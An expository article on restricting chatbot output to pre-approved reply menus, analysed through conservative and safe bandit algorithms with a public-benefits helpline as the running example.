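# Restricting language models to pre-approved responses: what safe bandit theory says about harm and helpfulness

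## A chatbot's reply as a choice among options

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots built on such models normally compose each reply afresh, so nobody has read it before the user does. Some of those replies are wrong. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder put 37 questions to a US government chatbot and got a mixture of right and wrong answers. An organisation that finds this too risky can write and check a finite list of replies beforehand and let the software choose among them. The list is called an approved menu, and the model or rule that picks from it is called the selector. Repeated choice from a list is known as a multi-armed bandit problem, and researchers have studied it since the 1930s. A newer branch of this research, safe bandits, limits the damage a learner may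 do while it learns which choices are good.

### Composing and choosing

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score for every token, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token using a sampling rule and appends it to the text. The sampling rule strongly affects the output. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model continues the prompt "Once upon a time" with a girl in a small village if it always picks the most likely token, and with rivers running backwards if it samples more freely.

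Free text is text that a model composes this way, without having to match an approved item. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token reply can take $10^{250}$ forms. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anyone to check.

Menus come in three kinds. The simplest contains complete replies with fixed wording. The second contains templates with slots to fill, such as "Your report is due on [date] at the [county] office". With 366 dates and 58 counties, this template yields 21,228 sentences. Reviewers read the template once and then have to trust the database that fills the slots. The third kind lists fixed actions, such as opening a form or transferring the user to a person. Chatbots already in use for public benefits mix the three kinds. The Connecticut Department of Social Services, in *Say Hello to Your New DSS Chatbot Assistant!*, describes a bot that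 answers common questions, checks the status of a case and guides people through applications.

*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, supports three ways to make a model act as the selector: reading the probability the model gives each option, restricting generation to the listed options, and letting the model write freely before a second step classifies the text as one of the options. Restricted generation usually relies on a mask, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before the model picks its next token. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of JSON, a data format in which only a quotation mark or a closing brace may follow an opening brace, so the mask removes everything else.

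Masking guarantees a listed output, but it can distort the choice among the options. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) constructs a case with two permitted strings, to which the unrestricted model gives probabilities of 0.06 and 0.004. Choosing between them in proportion to those probabilities would produce the second string about 6% of the time. Masked decoding produces it 40% of the time, because its first token looks plausible and the mask ignores how unlikely the rest is. When the list is short, scoring every complete reply and comparing the scores avoids this problem with little computation. A strict output format can also impair the model's reasoning, according to work from 2025 surveyed in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026). The proposed remedy is to let the model reason in free text first and restrict only the final answer.

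### Menu versus filter

A filter lets the model write freely, then blocks whatever looks harmful. Menus and filters both depend on a check. According to *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining model output, every output is guaranteed to satisfy a rule if software can check that rule soundly, meaning that it never passes a violation. For a menu, the rule is "this text is on the list", which a computer can check by comparing strings. For a filter on a benefits chatbot, the rule would be something like "this text will not mislead the user about what she is owed", and nobody has a sound check for that.

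Even rules about single words are hard to enforce on free text. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain others. One small model, Gemma 3 4B, avoided the forbidden words 34.0% of the time when it wasn't told about the ban and 91.2% of the time when the prompt listed them. Two methods of blocking the words during generation raised this to 98.5% and 96.4%. A system that can only choose replies from an approved list would send an unapproved one only because of a software bug.

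The menu's guarantee is narrow, though. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) says that constrained decoding in general guarantees what the decoder can emit, "not what the model prefers". Reviewers approve a text in advance, but whether it causes harm depends on who receives it. California lets people on food benefits file a periodic report up to a month late and still have their benefits reinstated, whereas a new application restarts a 30-day clock, as the company Propel explains in *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*. "Send the late report; you do not need to reapply" is therefore the right reply to someone two weeks late. Even if the reviewer made no mistake in approving that reply, someone three months late who follows it loses time she needed for a new application.

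Some systems fall between the two designs. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a bot that draws only on pre-vetted sources but still writes its replies as free text. When a question falls outside those sources, it says "I don't know the answer" or offers a link.

### The helpline as a bandit problem

Suppose a state runs a text helpline for public benefits. Its default reply gives the caseworkers' phone number and opening hours, and it has 20 other approved replies about topics such as late reports, missing documents and payment dates. For each incoming message, the selector sends one of these 21 replies. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* recommends a similar approach for agencies starting out, with templated responses to common questions and clickable options.

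A bandit problem has the same structure. In the basic version (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*), an algorithm has $K$ options and $T$ rounds. In each round it picks one option and sees only that option's reward. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay out differently. The terms apply to a chatbot as follows.

| Bandit term | On the helpline |
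|---|---|
| Arm | One of the 21 replies |
| Round | One message answered |
| Context | The user's message and the conversation so far |
| Reward | Helpfulness, from 0 to 1 |
| Cost | Harm, from 0 to 1 |
| Baseline or safe arm | The default reply |

Treating replies as arms is an established idea. For example, *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection* (2025) presents a bandit method that selects among language-model responses and learns from user feedback.

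Harm must be measured separately from user satisfaction because a reply can satisfy a user and still harm her. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, reported that incorrect answers from the US tax agency's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns. A taxpayer who got a clear, quick, wrong answer would probably have rated it highly. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), the learner observes both a reward and a cost after every choice. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) contains the closest formal match to the helpline. Its model has $K$ arms, each with an average reward and an average cost, and one arm's average cost is known to be at most a limit $\tau$. If the default reply has an expected harm of 0.02 and the limit is 0.05, the safety gap is the difference, 0.03.

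The learner starts with no information about how good each reply is. It tracks each reply's average reward and a confidence interval around that average, a range that very probably contains the true value. In Slivkins's version, the interval extends $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$ either side of the average, where $n is the number of times the learner has tried that reply. The upper-confidence-bound rule, UCB1, picks the reply whose interval has the highest upper end.

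Suppose the helpline receives $T=10{,}000$ messages and has only two replies. It has sent reply A 1,000 times with an average helpfulness of 0.70, so the upper end of A's interval is about 0.84. It has sent reply B only 100 times with an average of 0.55, but the upper end of B's interval is 0.98, so the rule picks B. If B's average stays at 0.55, its interval shrinks as it is used, and after about 226 total sends its upper end falls below A's and the rule switches to A. The rule can therefore pick a reply either because it has done well or because it has hardly been tried, which is how it balances using replies that have worked (exploitation) with testing uncertain ones (exploration).

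That optimism is uncomfortable on a benefits helpline, because the rule sends people B when there is little evidence about it. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) lists dialogue systems among the settings where designers may fear that such experiments do more harm than good. Its algorithm caps the total shortfall against the default as choices accumulate, while other methods set a limit for each choice.

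A reply about late reports can be excellent for one user and useless for the next, so the learner needs a policy, which is a rule that assigns a reply to each context. It also cannot keep a separate average reward for every message, because hardly any two messages are alike. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) makes the standard simplification, describing each pair of context and action by a list of numerical features and assuming that expected reward is a weighted sum of them. It is a large assumption that any such list captures what makes a reply to a distressed claimant helpful.

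### Coverage loss and selection loss

For a given message $x$, let $h^*(x)$ be the helpfulness of the best acceptable reply anyone could have written, where "acceptable" means within the harm limit. Let $h_M(x)$ be the helpfulness of the best acceptable reply on the menu, and $h(x,a)$ that of the reply $a$ the selector sends. Adding and subtracting $h_M(x)$ splits the helpfulness lost:

$$h^*(x)-h(x,a)=\underbrace{h^*(x)-h_M(x)}_{\text{coverage loss}}+\underbrace{h_M(x)-h(x,a)}_{\text{selection loss}}$$

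Coverage loss occurs when the right reply is not among the pre-approved ones, and selection loss occurs when the selector picks a worse reply than the best one available. Invented figures for 1,000 messages illustrate how the two losses can differ.

| Messages | Best possible reply | Best on menu | Reply sent | Coverage loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 routine | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0 | 28 |
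| 200 unusual cases | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 80 | 10 |
| 100 in a language the menu lacks | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 70 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | | | | 150 | 38 |

The helpline loses 188 points of helpfulness, four fifths of them to coverage. A better selector can recover at most 38.

Bandit theory measures performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice in the allowed set. On the helpline that is the 38, and the 150 is not part of the calculation. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) compares the learner with the best safe action in a given decision set, and *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* compares it with the best policy that meets the cost limit. Wu and colleagues, who work without contexts, compare it with the single best arm, which on the helpline would mean sending everyone the same reply.

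If the menu contains only the default reply, the selector cannot choose wrongly, so regret is zero. But if that reply is worth 0.10 to each user in the table, the helpline delivers only 100 of a possible 870 points. A theorem that a safety constraint adds little regret can therefore hold even when the menu omits most of what users need.

The bandit literature treats coverage loss in one setting, where the options form a continuum, such as all prices between 0 and 1, and the algorithm tries only a finite subset $S$. Slivkins writes the total loss over $T$ rounds as the regret within $S$ plus $T$ times a "discretization error", the gap between the best option overall and the best in $S$. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (2020), on allocating conservation patrols, makes the same split and identifies the discretization error as the barrier to bringing average regret down to zero. A good algorithm's regret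 within $S$ grows roughly with the square root of $T$, so that part of the loss shrinks per round, while the discretization error stays the same every round. Over 10,000 messages like those in the table, the helpline's coverage loss reaches 1,500 points however well the selector learns.

Neighbouring prices earn similar revenue, so a finer grid of prices shrinks the error at a known rate. Replies have no obvious grid. For example, adding "not" to a sentence about eligibility barely changes the text but reverses its effect. Even if replies could be arranged so that neighbours were about equally helpful, a grid with spacing 0.1 in ten dimensions would have ten billion points. Quadrupling the number of replies also doubles the standard regret bound for choosing among them, and people have to check every addition.

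The size of coverage loss is harder to measure in practice, because a log of selected replies has no data on what users would have got from a reply that was never written. In two pilots, Propel tried a fixed triage flow with about 1,300 Californians who had missed a food-benefit payment, and a free-text AI chat with about 1,000 people nationwide. The chat correctly interpreted "smrf" as Hawaii's shorthand for its Six Month Report Form, and it switched to Haitian Creole when a user did, though nobody had designed it to. Both tools did modestly better than control groups at getting benefits restored. The pilots show that cases a fixed flow doesn't cover turn up quickly, but not how much helpfulness the flow loses on them, because they involved different populations and Propel published no direct comparison.

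Researchers at Rutgers reviewed 56 state food-benefit websites and found that 11 had a chatbot, only four of which supported Spanish. Code for America found that nearly half the people who used a New York nutrition programme's virtual assistant believed they were starting an application, although the assistant could not take one. In a randomised trial that Chen and colleagues ran with 125 caseworkers, seeing a chatbot's free-text answers raised accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, with larger gains on harder questions. A list of 20 replies would presumably help least with those harder questions. But caseworkers are better placed than members of the public to notice a bad answer.

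### Three questions for any scheme

Schemes that limit a chatbot's output differ in what they bound. The limit may apply to the total over all users so far, as in conservative bandits, or to each reply separately, as in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019). It may also apply to expected harm, but an expected harm of 0.05 can mean a trivial nuisance for everyone or a disaster for one user in twenty. *Safety by Design* (2026) instead limits the harm that actually occurs, requiring it to stay below a threshold with high probability.

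Next comes what the scheme loses, and here coverage loss and selection loss need separate answers, because more data reduces only the second.

Finally, *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* assumes that the safe arm's average reward and cost are known. The helpline's designers would therefore have to know in advance how much harm the default reply does, which is probably not zero. A user whose report is due tomorrow may lose a month of benefits if the reply is a phone number with a two-hour queue.

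## Conservative bandits: a limit on average loss

Wu and colleagues introduce their problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a little money whenever a visitor clicks on its landing page. The manager wants a bandit algorithm to look for better content, but Zonlex needs cash and cannot let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any time. An ordinary bandit algorithm does not guarantee this. The benefits helpline has much the same problem, with helpfulness in place of revenue.

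Formally, there is a default arm, numbered 0, and $K$ other arms. Arm $i$ has an average reward $\mu_i$ between 0 and 1, and $I_s$ is the arm the algorithm picks in round $s$. The designer chooses a tolerance $\alpha$, such as 0.1, and requires

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every round }t.$$

The left side is the total expected reward so far. The right side is what the default alone would have earned, minus the tolerated fraction. The constraint is cumulative, so it allows individual bad rounds. Because it applies at every $t$, the algorithm cannot exceed the allowed loss early and make up for it later.

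### The budget, step by step

The budget is the left side minus the right side, which is how far the total is above the floor. Each use of the default raises it by $\alpha\mu_0$, and each use of arm $i$ changes it by $\mu_i-(1-\alpha)\mu_0$. Suppose the helpline's default reply averages 0.5 in helpfulness and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Then each default reply adds 0.05 to the budget, a reply that averages 0.7 adds 0.25, and one that averages 0 subtracts 0.45.

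The algorithm doesn't know the true averages, so it cannot compute the budget exactly. Conservative UCB, the method Wu and colleagues propose, uses a pessimistic estimate instead. For each message it does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for the average helpfulness of each reply.
2. It finds the optimistic reply, the one that UCB1 would pick.
3. It works out what the budget would be after sending that reply, valuing every non-default reply, past and present, at the lower end of its interval and never below zero.
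4. If the result is zero or more, it sends the optimistic reply. Otherwise it sends the default.

If every interval contains the true average, the real budget is at least as large as the pessimistic one, so the constraint holds. The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they contain the true averages in all rounds at once, where the designer picks $\delta$.

On the helpline's first message, the optimistic reply has never been tried, so its lower end is zero. Sending it would put the budget at −0.45, so the helpline sends the default instead. Nine default replies add the missing 0.45, so the first experiment is message 10. After one observation the lower end is still zero, so the helpline needs nine more default replies before the next experiment.

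This can go on for a long time. The simplest interval in the paper extends $\sqrt{2\log(Ks^3/\delta)/s}$ either side of the average after $s$ sends. With $K=20$ and $\delta=0.05$, a reply that averages 0.7 earns no credit until its 78th send. If all 20 alternatives average 0.7, the algorithm tries them about equally often, and at one experiment in ten it needs roughly 15,600 messages to get that far. Nine tenths of those users would get a reply worth 0.5 when every alternative was better. (The paper also gives a tighter interval that works better in practice.)

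Garcelon and colleagues observed the same over-caution in simulation. They compared Conservative UCB with a version that could evaluate the constraint exactly, and the exact version had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB. Most of the extra regret in that test therefore came from the loose lower bounds, not the constraint itself. Their own algorithm picks the most promising reply that passes the budget test, instead of using the default whenever the most promising reply overall fails. They also consider checking the constraint only once every set number of rounds, as in a weekly review, which leaves more room to experiment between checks.

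When the default's average is also uncertain, comparing a pessimistic value for the candidate with an optimistic value for the default counts their shared uncertainty twice. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by bounding the difference between the two directly. In a small simulation with 200 rounds, this cut the share of rounds spent on the default from 88.2% to 19.4%, and revaluing past choices as evidence came in cut it to 0.5%. These figures depend on having some earlier data on varied options. Without such data, as for an organisation that has only ever sent its default reply, the share fell from 94.1% to 12.1%.

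*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) makes the constraint stricter and still experiments sooner. It requires the reward actually received, rather than its expected value, to stay above the floor with certainty. The algorithm adds up the rewards it has received, assumes the next experiment will return zero, and goes ahead if the total would still be high enough. On the helpline, it would also wait until message 10 before experimenting. But if that user scores the reply 0.7, the budget rises by 0.25 at once, and if later replies also score 0.7, the algorithm never needs the default again. The method assumes that the default's reward is a known constant or lies in a known range above zero.

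### What the constraint costs in helpfulness

For Conservative UCB, Wu and colleagues prove that regret after $n$ rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows with the logarithm of $n$. Ordinary UCB already pays $\sqrt{nKL}$. The other term is the price of the constraint, and apart from $L$ it doesn't grow with the number of messages.

With $K=20$ and $\mu_0=0.5$, tightening $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the extra term from $400L$ to $4{,}000L$. For 10,000 messages and the simple interval above, $L$ is about 67, so even $400L$ is about 27,000 points of helpfulness. That is more than the helpline could lose, since sending everyone the default loses at most 5,000 points. The bound becomes informative only with much more traffic. The last row of the table ignores the constants omitted by "of order" and assumes that the best reply averages 0.7.

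| | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Budget added by one default reply | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| First experiment | message 10 | message 100 |
| Extra term in the regret bound | $400L$ | $4{,}000L$ |
| Messages before the bound beats always sending the default | about 300,000 | about 2.4 million |

A lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on $\alpha$ in the worst case. For any algorithm that keeps the constraint, some set of average rewards makes its expected regret at least the larger of $K/((16e+8)\alpha\mu_0)$ and $\sqrt{Kn}/\sqrt{16e+8}$. This has the same form as the upper bound, up to constants and $L$. On the helpline with 10,000 messages, however, it comes to only 62 points at $\alpha=0.1$ and 78 at $\alpha=0.01$. The two bounds therefore show how worst-case regret grows as the limit tightens, but for a service of this size they differ by a factor of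 several hundred. The lower bound holds even if the algorithm has to meet the constraint only in the final round, so in the worst case, being allowed to break it earlier would help little.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, sharpened both bounds. Write $\Delta_0$ for the gap between the best arm's average and the default's. Up to logarithmic factors, the price of the constraint is

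$$\frac{K\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, the helpline's figure is 320 if the best reply averages 0.7, but only 67 if it averages 0.51, because falling back on the default loses little reward when the default is nearly as good as the best reply. Yang and colleagues point out that the original lower bound requires $\Delta_0$ to be at least nine times $\alpha\mu_0$, which here means the best reply must average at least 0.95.

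A simpler method, BudgetFirst, sends the default until the budget covers the worst loss that ordinary UCB could incur over the whole period, then switches to UCB. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the $\sqrt{n}$ term by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, or 20 on the helpline, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a separate term. Over a million messages, BudgetFirst would begin with about 200,000 default replies, again ignoring constants. Over 10,000 messages, it would never experiment. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overestimating the budget needed, not to saving first. If the designer knows $\mu_0$ and $\Delta_0$, a tighter calculation gives a starting budget that doesn't depend on the length of the period, and saving first is then close to optimal. But to know $\Delta_0$, the designer would need to know how good the best reply is before trying it.

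Wu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated problem with five arms. The default averaged 0.5, one arm 0.6 and the other three 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds, average regret rose as $\alpha$ approached zero. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, Conservative UCB did nearly as well as ordinary UCB in the long run. A competing algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had very low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds. Having to learn the default's average made little difference. The test is gentle, though, because no arm is as bad as a reply that sends someone to the wrong office. At $\alpha=0.1$ the floor is also only 0.45 per round, so one choice of the default offsets one use of a 0.4 arm.

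All these results assume that each arm's average reward stays fixed. On a real helpline it can change overnight, for example if the state moves a filing deadline and a correct reply becomes wrong. The adversarial setting drops this assumption and lets the rewards of every arm except the default change arbitrarily within [0, 1]. Wu and colleagues again use the default whenever the budget runs low, but the bound on the extra regret from this constraint rises to order $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, which for the helpline is $8{,}000L^2$ at $\alpha=0.1$. They left open whether the problem is really that much harder or whether a better algorithm or proof would lower the bound.

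In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extended the approach to contexts. Their algorithm makes the optimistic choice only if the constraint would hold even under the worst reward formula consistent with the data. In a simulation with 100 actions and four features, it never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, while the unconstrained version broke it in a substantial share of them. The extra loss from caution stops growing with time, but the bound on the number of default choices includes a factor of $114d^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. This factor is 1,824 for four features and about 67 million for 768, a plausible number for describing a message. In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) replaced the linear formula with a neural network and still proved that the constraint holds with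 high probability. They assume that the network's class of functions contains the true expected loss of each option, and that every loss lies between 0 and 1.

### What the budget can pay for

After 1,000 default replies at $\alpha=0.1$, the helpline has a budget of 50. Each reply of zero value reduces the budget by 0.45, so the helpline can send about 111 of them. The constraint therefore lets the helpline give one user in ten a worthless reply indefinitely, provided the others get replies as good as the default. The users who get worthless replies don't have to be a random tenth. If 10% of messages arrive in Spanish, the helpline can send every Spanish speaker a worthless reply and still meet the limit exactly.

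The limit loosens as good replies accumulate. If the helpline finds a reply that averages 0.7 and sends it 1,000 times, the budget grows by 250, which is enough to allow 555 worthless replies. The algorithm gains nothing by sending replies already known to be worthless, but this surplus would also cover a long run of mistakes on, say, a newly added reply that nobody has tested on real users.

The permitted total loss also grows with traffic, from 500 points over 10,000 messages to 50,000 over a million. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected total loss relative to the default to an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10,000 messages to a million would raise the permitted loss by about half. Its default is a fixed distribution over arms rather than a single arm.

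Limiting average loss makes sense for Zonlex because a dollar gained on Tuesday replaces a dollar lost on Monday. But a good answer to one language model user doesn't help another who got a bad one.

The reward scale also stops at zero, so a reply that leads someone to lose her home scores no worse than an irrelevant one. Either one reduces the budget by 0.45, which nine default replies restore. If the harm is rare, it barely changes the average. A reply worth 0.8 to 999 users in 1,000 and disastrous for the other one averages 0.7992, and the helpline would have to send it tens of millions of times before a confidence interval could distinguish that from 0.8.

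Extending the scale downwards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the worst outcome counts as −1,000 and the helpline rescales the range from −1,000 to 1 to [0, 1], as the theorem requires. The default now scores 0.9995. To keep the old limit of 0.05 points per message, $\alpha$ must fall to about 0.00005, and the extra regret term rises from $400L$ to about $400{,}000L$ on the new scale. Rescaling is impossible if there is no worst outcome.

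Liaw and Plaut (2025) write in *Learning When Not to Learn* that guarantees such as those of Wu and colleagues and Kazerouni and colleagues generally require that the violation in any one round is bounded and that the default meets the constraint by a known margin. Together these assumptions let the algorithm build up enough margin to offset the violation from any single experiment. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or act, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. They prove that a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only on inputs fairly close to familiar ones, and its regret bound grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes it a poor fit for text.

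In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. If every reply carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of irreparable harm, the average payoff is 0.999, but the product over 10,000 messages is about 1 in 22,000, so a catastrophe is almost certain. They prove that, in general, a learner that seldom consults a human mentor is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But the learner can do nearly as well as the mentor, while asking less and less often, if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation applies to similar ones.

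### Late and missing reports of harm

Conservative UCB also requires an observed reward for each reply it sends. These observations can be noisy, as long as the noise averages out. But suppose a reply wrongly tells people that they need not file a report. Users like the quick answer and rate it 0.7, then lose their benefits a month later, so its true value is zero. Each send adds 0.25 to the recorded budget but takes 0.45 from the real one, so after 1,000 sends this reply has raised the recorded budget by 250 points and lowered the real one by 450. More data doesn't help, because the confidence interval narrows around 0.7. The theorem still holds, since it applies to the average of whatever the helpline records.

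Evidence of harm may arrive late, if it arrives at all. A helpline that answers 100 messages a day, with harm that surfaces after 30 days, handles 3,000 more messages before it learns what happened to the first user. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Prudent-Banker*, call the losses that build up in the meantime a "hidden debt". Their algorithm mixes a trusted baseline with a learner and gives the learner more weight only when the feedback so far shows that the baseline is clearly worse. Losses not yet observed could reverse that comparison, so the algorithm requires stronger evidence as delays grow. Its loss relative to the baseline stays nearly constant, and its worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{D}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $D$ is the sum of all the delays, measured in rounds. For 10,000 helpline messages with a 30-day delay, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 and $\sqrt{D}$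 is about 5,500.

The result also requires a baseline that gives every action some probability. Hu and colleagues cite Lattimore's proof that, when rewards can change arbitrarily, an algorithm with constant regret against one fixed arm must have regret proportional to $T$ against some other arm. Such an algorithm has to choose the fixed arm almost every time, so it cannot find out whether another has become better. For the helpline, the baseline would have to send each of the 20 other replies sometimes, which is riskier than always giving out the caseworkers' phone number.

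Delayed feedback is manageable when the delay follows a stable pattern. *Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints* (2022) treats rewards and costs that arrive late or fall outside a fixed window. Using the probability that feedback arrives within the window, it proves that both regret and total constraint violation still grow more slowly than the number of rounds. A helpline could apply this result if it knew, for instance, that 60% of harmed users complain within a month. It cannot get that figure from its message log, because a user who lost her benefits and gave up leaves the same record as one who got what she needed. The agency might estimate it better by matching helpline users to case files, which show closed cases whether or not anyone complained.

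## Safe linear bandits: a limit on every single choice

A cumulative budget lets the helpline pay for one user's bad reply with other users' good ones. A per-round constraint forbids that trade. The expected harm of every reply must stay within a limit $\tau$, however well earlier rounds went. If $c(a_t)$ is the expected harm of the reply sent in round $t$, the requirement is

$$\Pr\bigl(c(a_t)\le\tau\ \text{ for every round } t\bigr)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

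The probability $\delta$ allows for data that are misleading by chance. With $\tau=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, there is at least a 99% chance that the helpline never sends a reply whose expected harm exceeds 0.05.

Unlike a conservative bandit, a safe bandit has to establish that each reply is acceptable before sending it. It therefore has to infer the reply's harm from other replies it has already sent, and much of the research uses a linear model to do this.

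### The linear model

In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis describe each option by a vector $x$ of $d$ numerical features. Harm is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner doesn't know the weights. It does know an upper limit $S$ on the length of the weight vector. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, works as follows:

1. It finds the safe starting set, the options that would meet the limit under any weights of length up to $S$. In the simplest case these are the options whose own vectors are no longer than $\tau/S$.
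2. For a fixed number of rounds, it picks options at random from this set and records the results.
3. It estimates the weights from the data and draws a confidence region around the estimate, which very probably contains the true weights.
4. It keeps every option that meets the limit under all the weights in the region.
5. Among these, it picks the option that looks best under the most favourable weights in the region. It then updates the estimate and repeats steps 3 to 5.

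The algorithm is thus pessimistic about harm and optimistic about everything else. As the region shrinks, more options pass step 4.

In the original version, one set of weights determines both the harm and the loss the learner wants to minimise, and the learner observes only the loss. That suits a power grid, one of the original examples, better than a helpline, where harm and helpfulness need separate weights. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, by Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, uses separate weights for the two, and the learner gets a noisy observation of each after every choice.

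### An example with two features

Suppose the helpline scores each reply from 0 to 1 on two features: how much it instructs the user to act, and how much it depends on a deadline. The true harm weights are 0.02 for instructions and 0.04 for deadlines. The selector isn't given these weights, but experts are sure that both lie between 0 and 0.10. The harm limit for each reply is 0.05.

| Reply | Instruction | Deadline | True harm | Worst possible harm at the start |
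|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep a copy of anything you send us" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| "Most households report twice a year" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.03 |
| "Send the late report; you do not need to reapply" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The first two replies are in the safe starting set. The third would meet the limit, but the selector can't verify this, so it excludes that reply.

The helpline now sends each of the first two replies $n$ times. If individual harm scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, a margin of two standard errors around each average is $0.1/\sqrt n$. Dividing by the feature value of 0.3 gives a margin of about $0.33/\sqrt n$ on each weight. If the averages come out at their true values, the worst plausible harm of the late-report reply is

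$$\Bigl(0.02+\tfrac{0.33}{\sqrt n}\Bigr)+0.5\Bigl(0.04+\tfrac{0.33}{\sqrt n}\Bigr)\approx 0.04+\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}.$$

This is 0.09 after 100 sends of each reply and 0.065 after 400. It reaches 0.05 after 2,500, and the selector then admits the late-report reply without having tried it on anyone.

The proven guarantee requires far more data than the 5,000 messages calculated above, because it has to hold for every round at once and for any arrangement of options. With the same figures, a million messages and standard settings, Amani and colleagues' formula for the length of the starting phase gives more than 400,000 messages.

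### Regret when the best reply is close to the limit

Besides the usual cost of learning, Safe-LUCB has what Amani and colleagues call the regret of safety. The best permitted option may be missing from the set that the algorithm can show to be safe, and until it gets in, the algorithm has to use something worse. How long this takes depends on the slack, the distance between the limit and the harm of the best permitted option. The late-report reply has a slack of 0.01. (Amani and colleagues call this distance the safety gap, a term that Pacchiano and colleagues use for the same distance measured at the known safe option. The helpline's safety gap of 0.03 is of the second kind.)

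If the slack is positive and the learner knows it, a long enough starting phase ensures that the best option is among those the learner considers safe. The length needed is proportional to one over the slack squared, so halving the slack quadruples it, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$. Total regret is then of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms, the same rate as without a constraint. If the slack is zero or unknown, the proven rate is $T^{2/3}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this raises regret from 100 to 464 over 10,000 messages, and from 1,000 to 10,000 over a million.

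Amani and colleagues left open whether the $T^{2/3}$ regret bound could be improved. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) reports that a modified version of its algorithm achieves $\sqrt T\log T$ regret in the same setting.

On a menu, zero slack causes more loss than either rate suggests. The $T^{2/3}$ proof relies on a continuous range of options, which lets the learner pick an option slightly milder than the best one and move closer as its estimates improve. Suppose the helpline has a blunter late-report reply with feature scores of 1 and 0.75. Its true harm is exactly 0.05, which is allowed, but its worst plausible harm stays above 0.05 however much data comes in, so the helpline can never send it. If that reply is 0.1 more helpful than the next best one, the helpline loses 1,000 points over 10,000 messages and keeps losing at the same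 rate. Amani and colleagues assume positive slack in every round when they extend their method to a finite list of options.

### A floor on helpfulness

Khezeli and Bitar, in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, put the limit on expected reward instead of harm. Their learner knows a baseline arm with an expected reward of at least $b_0$, and every choice must have an expected reward of at least a lower value $b$. They call the difference $b_0-b$ an "exploration budget". Unlike the budget of a conservative bandit, it is the same in every round, and the learner cannot save any of it for later rounds.

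The algorithm explores by mixing a small share of a random arm into the baseline arm. The share is small enough that even the worst random arm could not push the mixture below the floor. Once the algorithm has enough data, it switches to the arm that looks best, if a pessimistic estimate of that arm's reward clears the floor. Expected regret is of order $\sqrt T\log T$.

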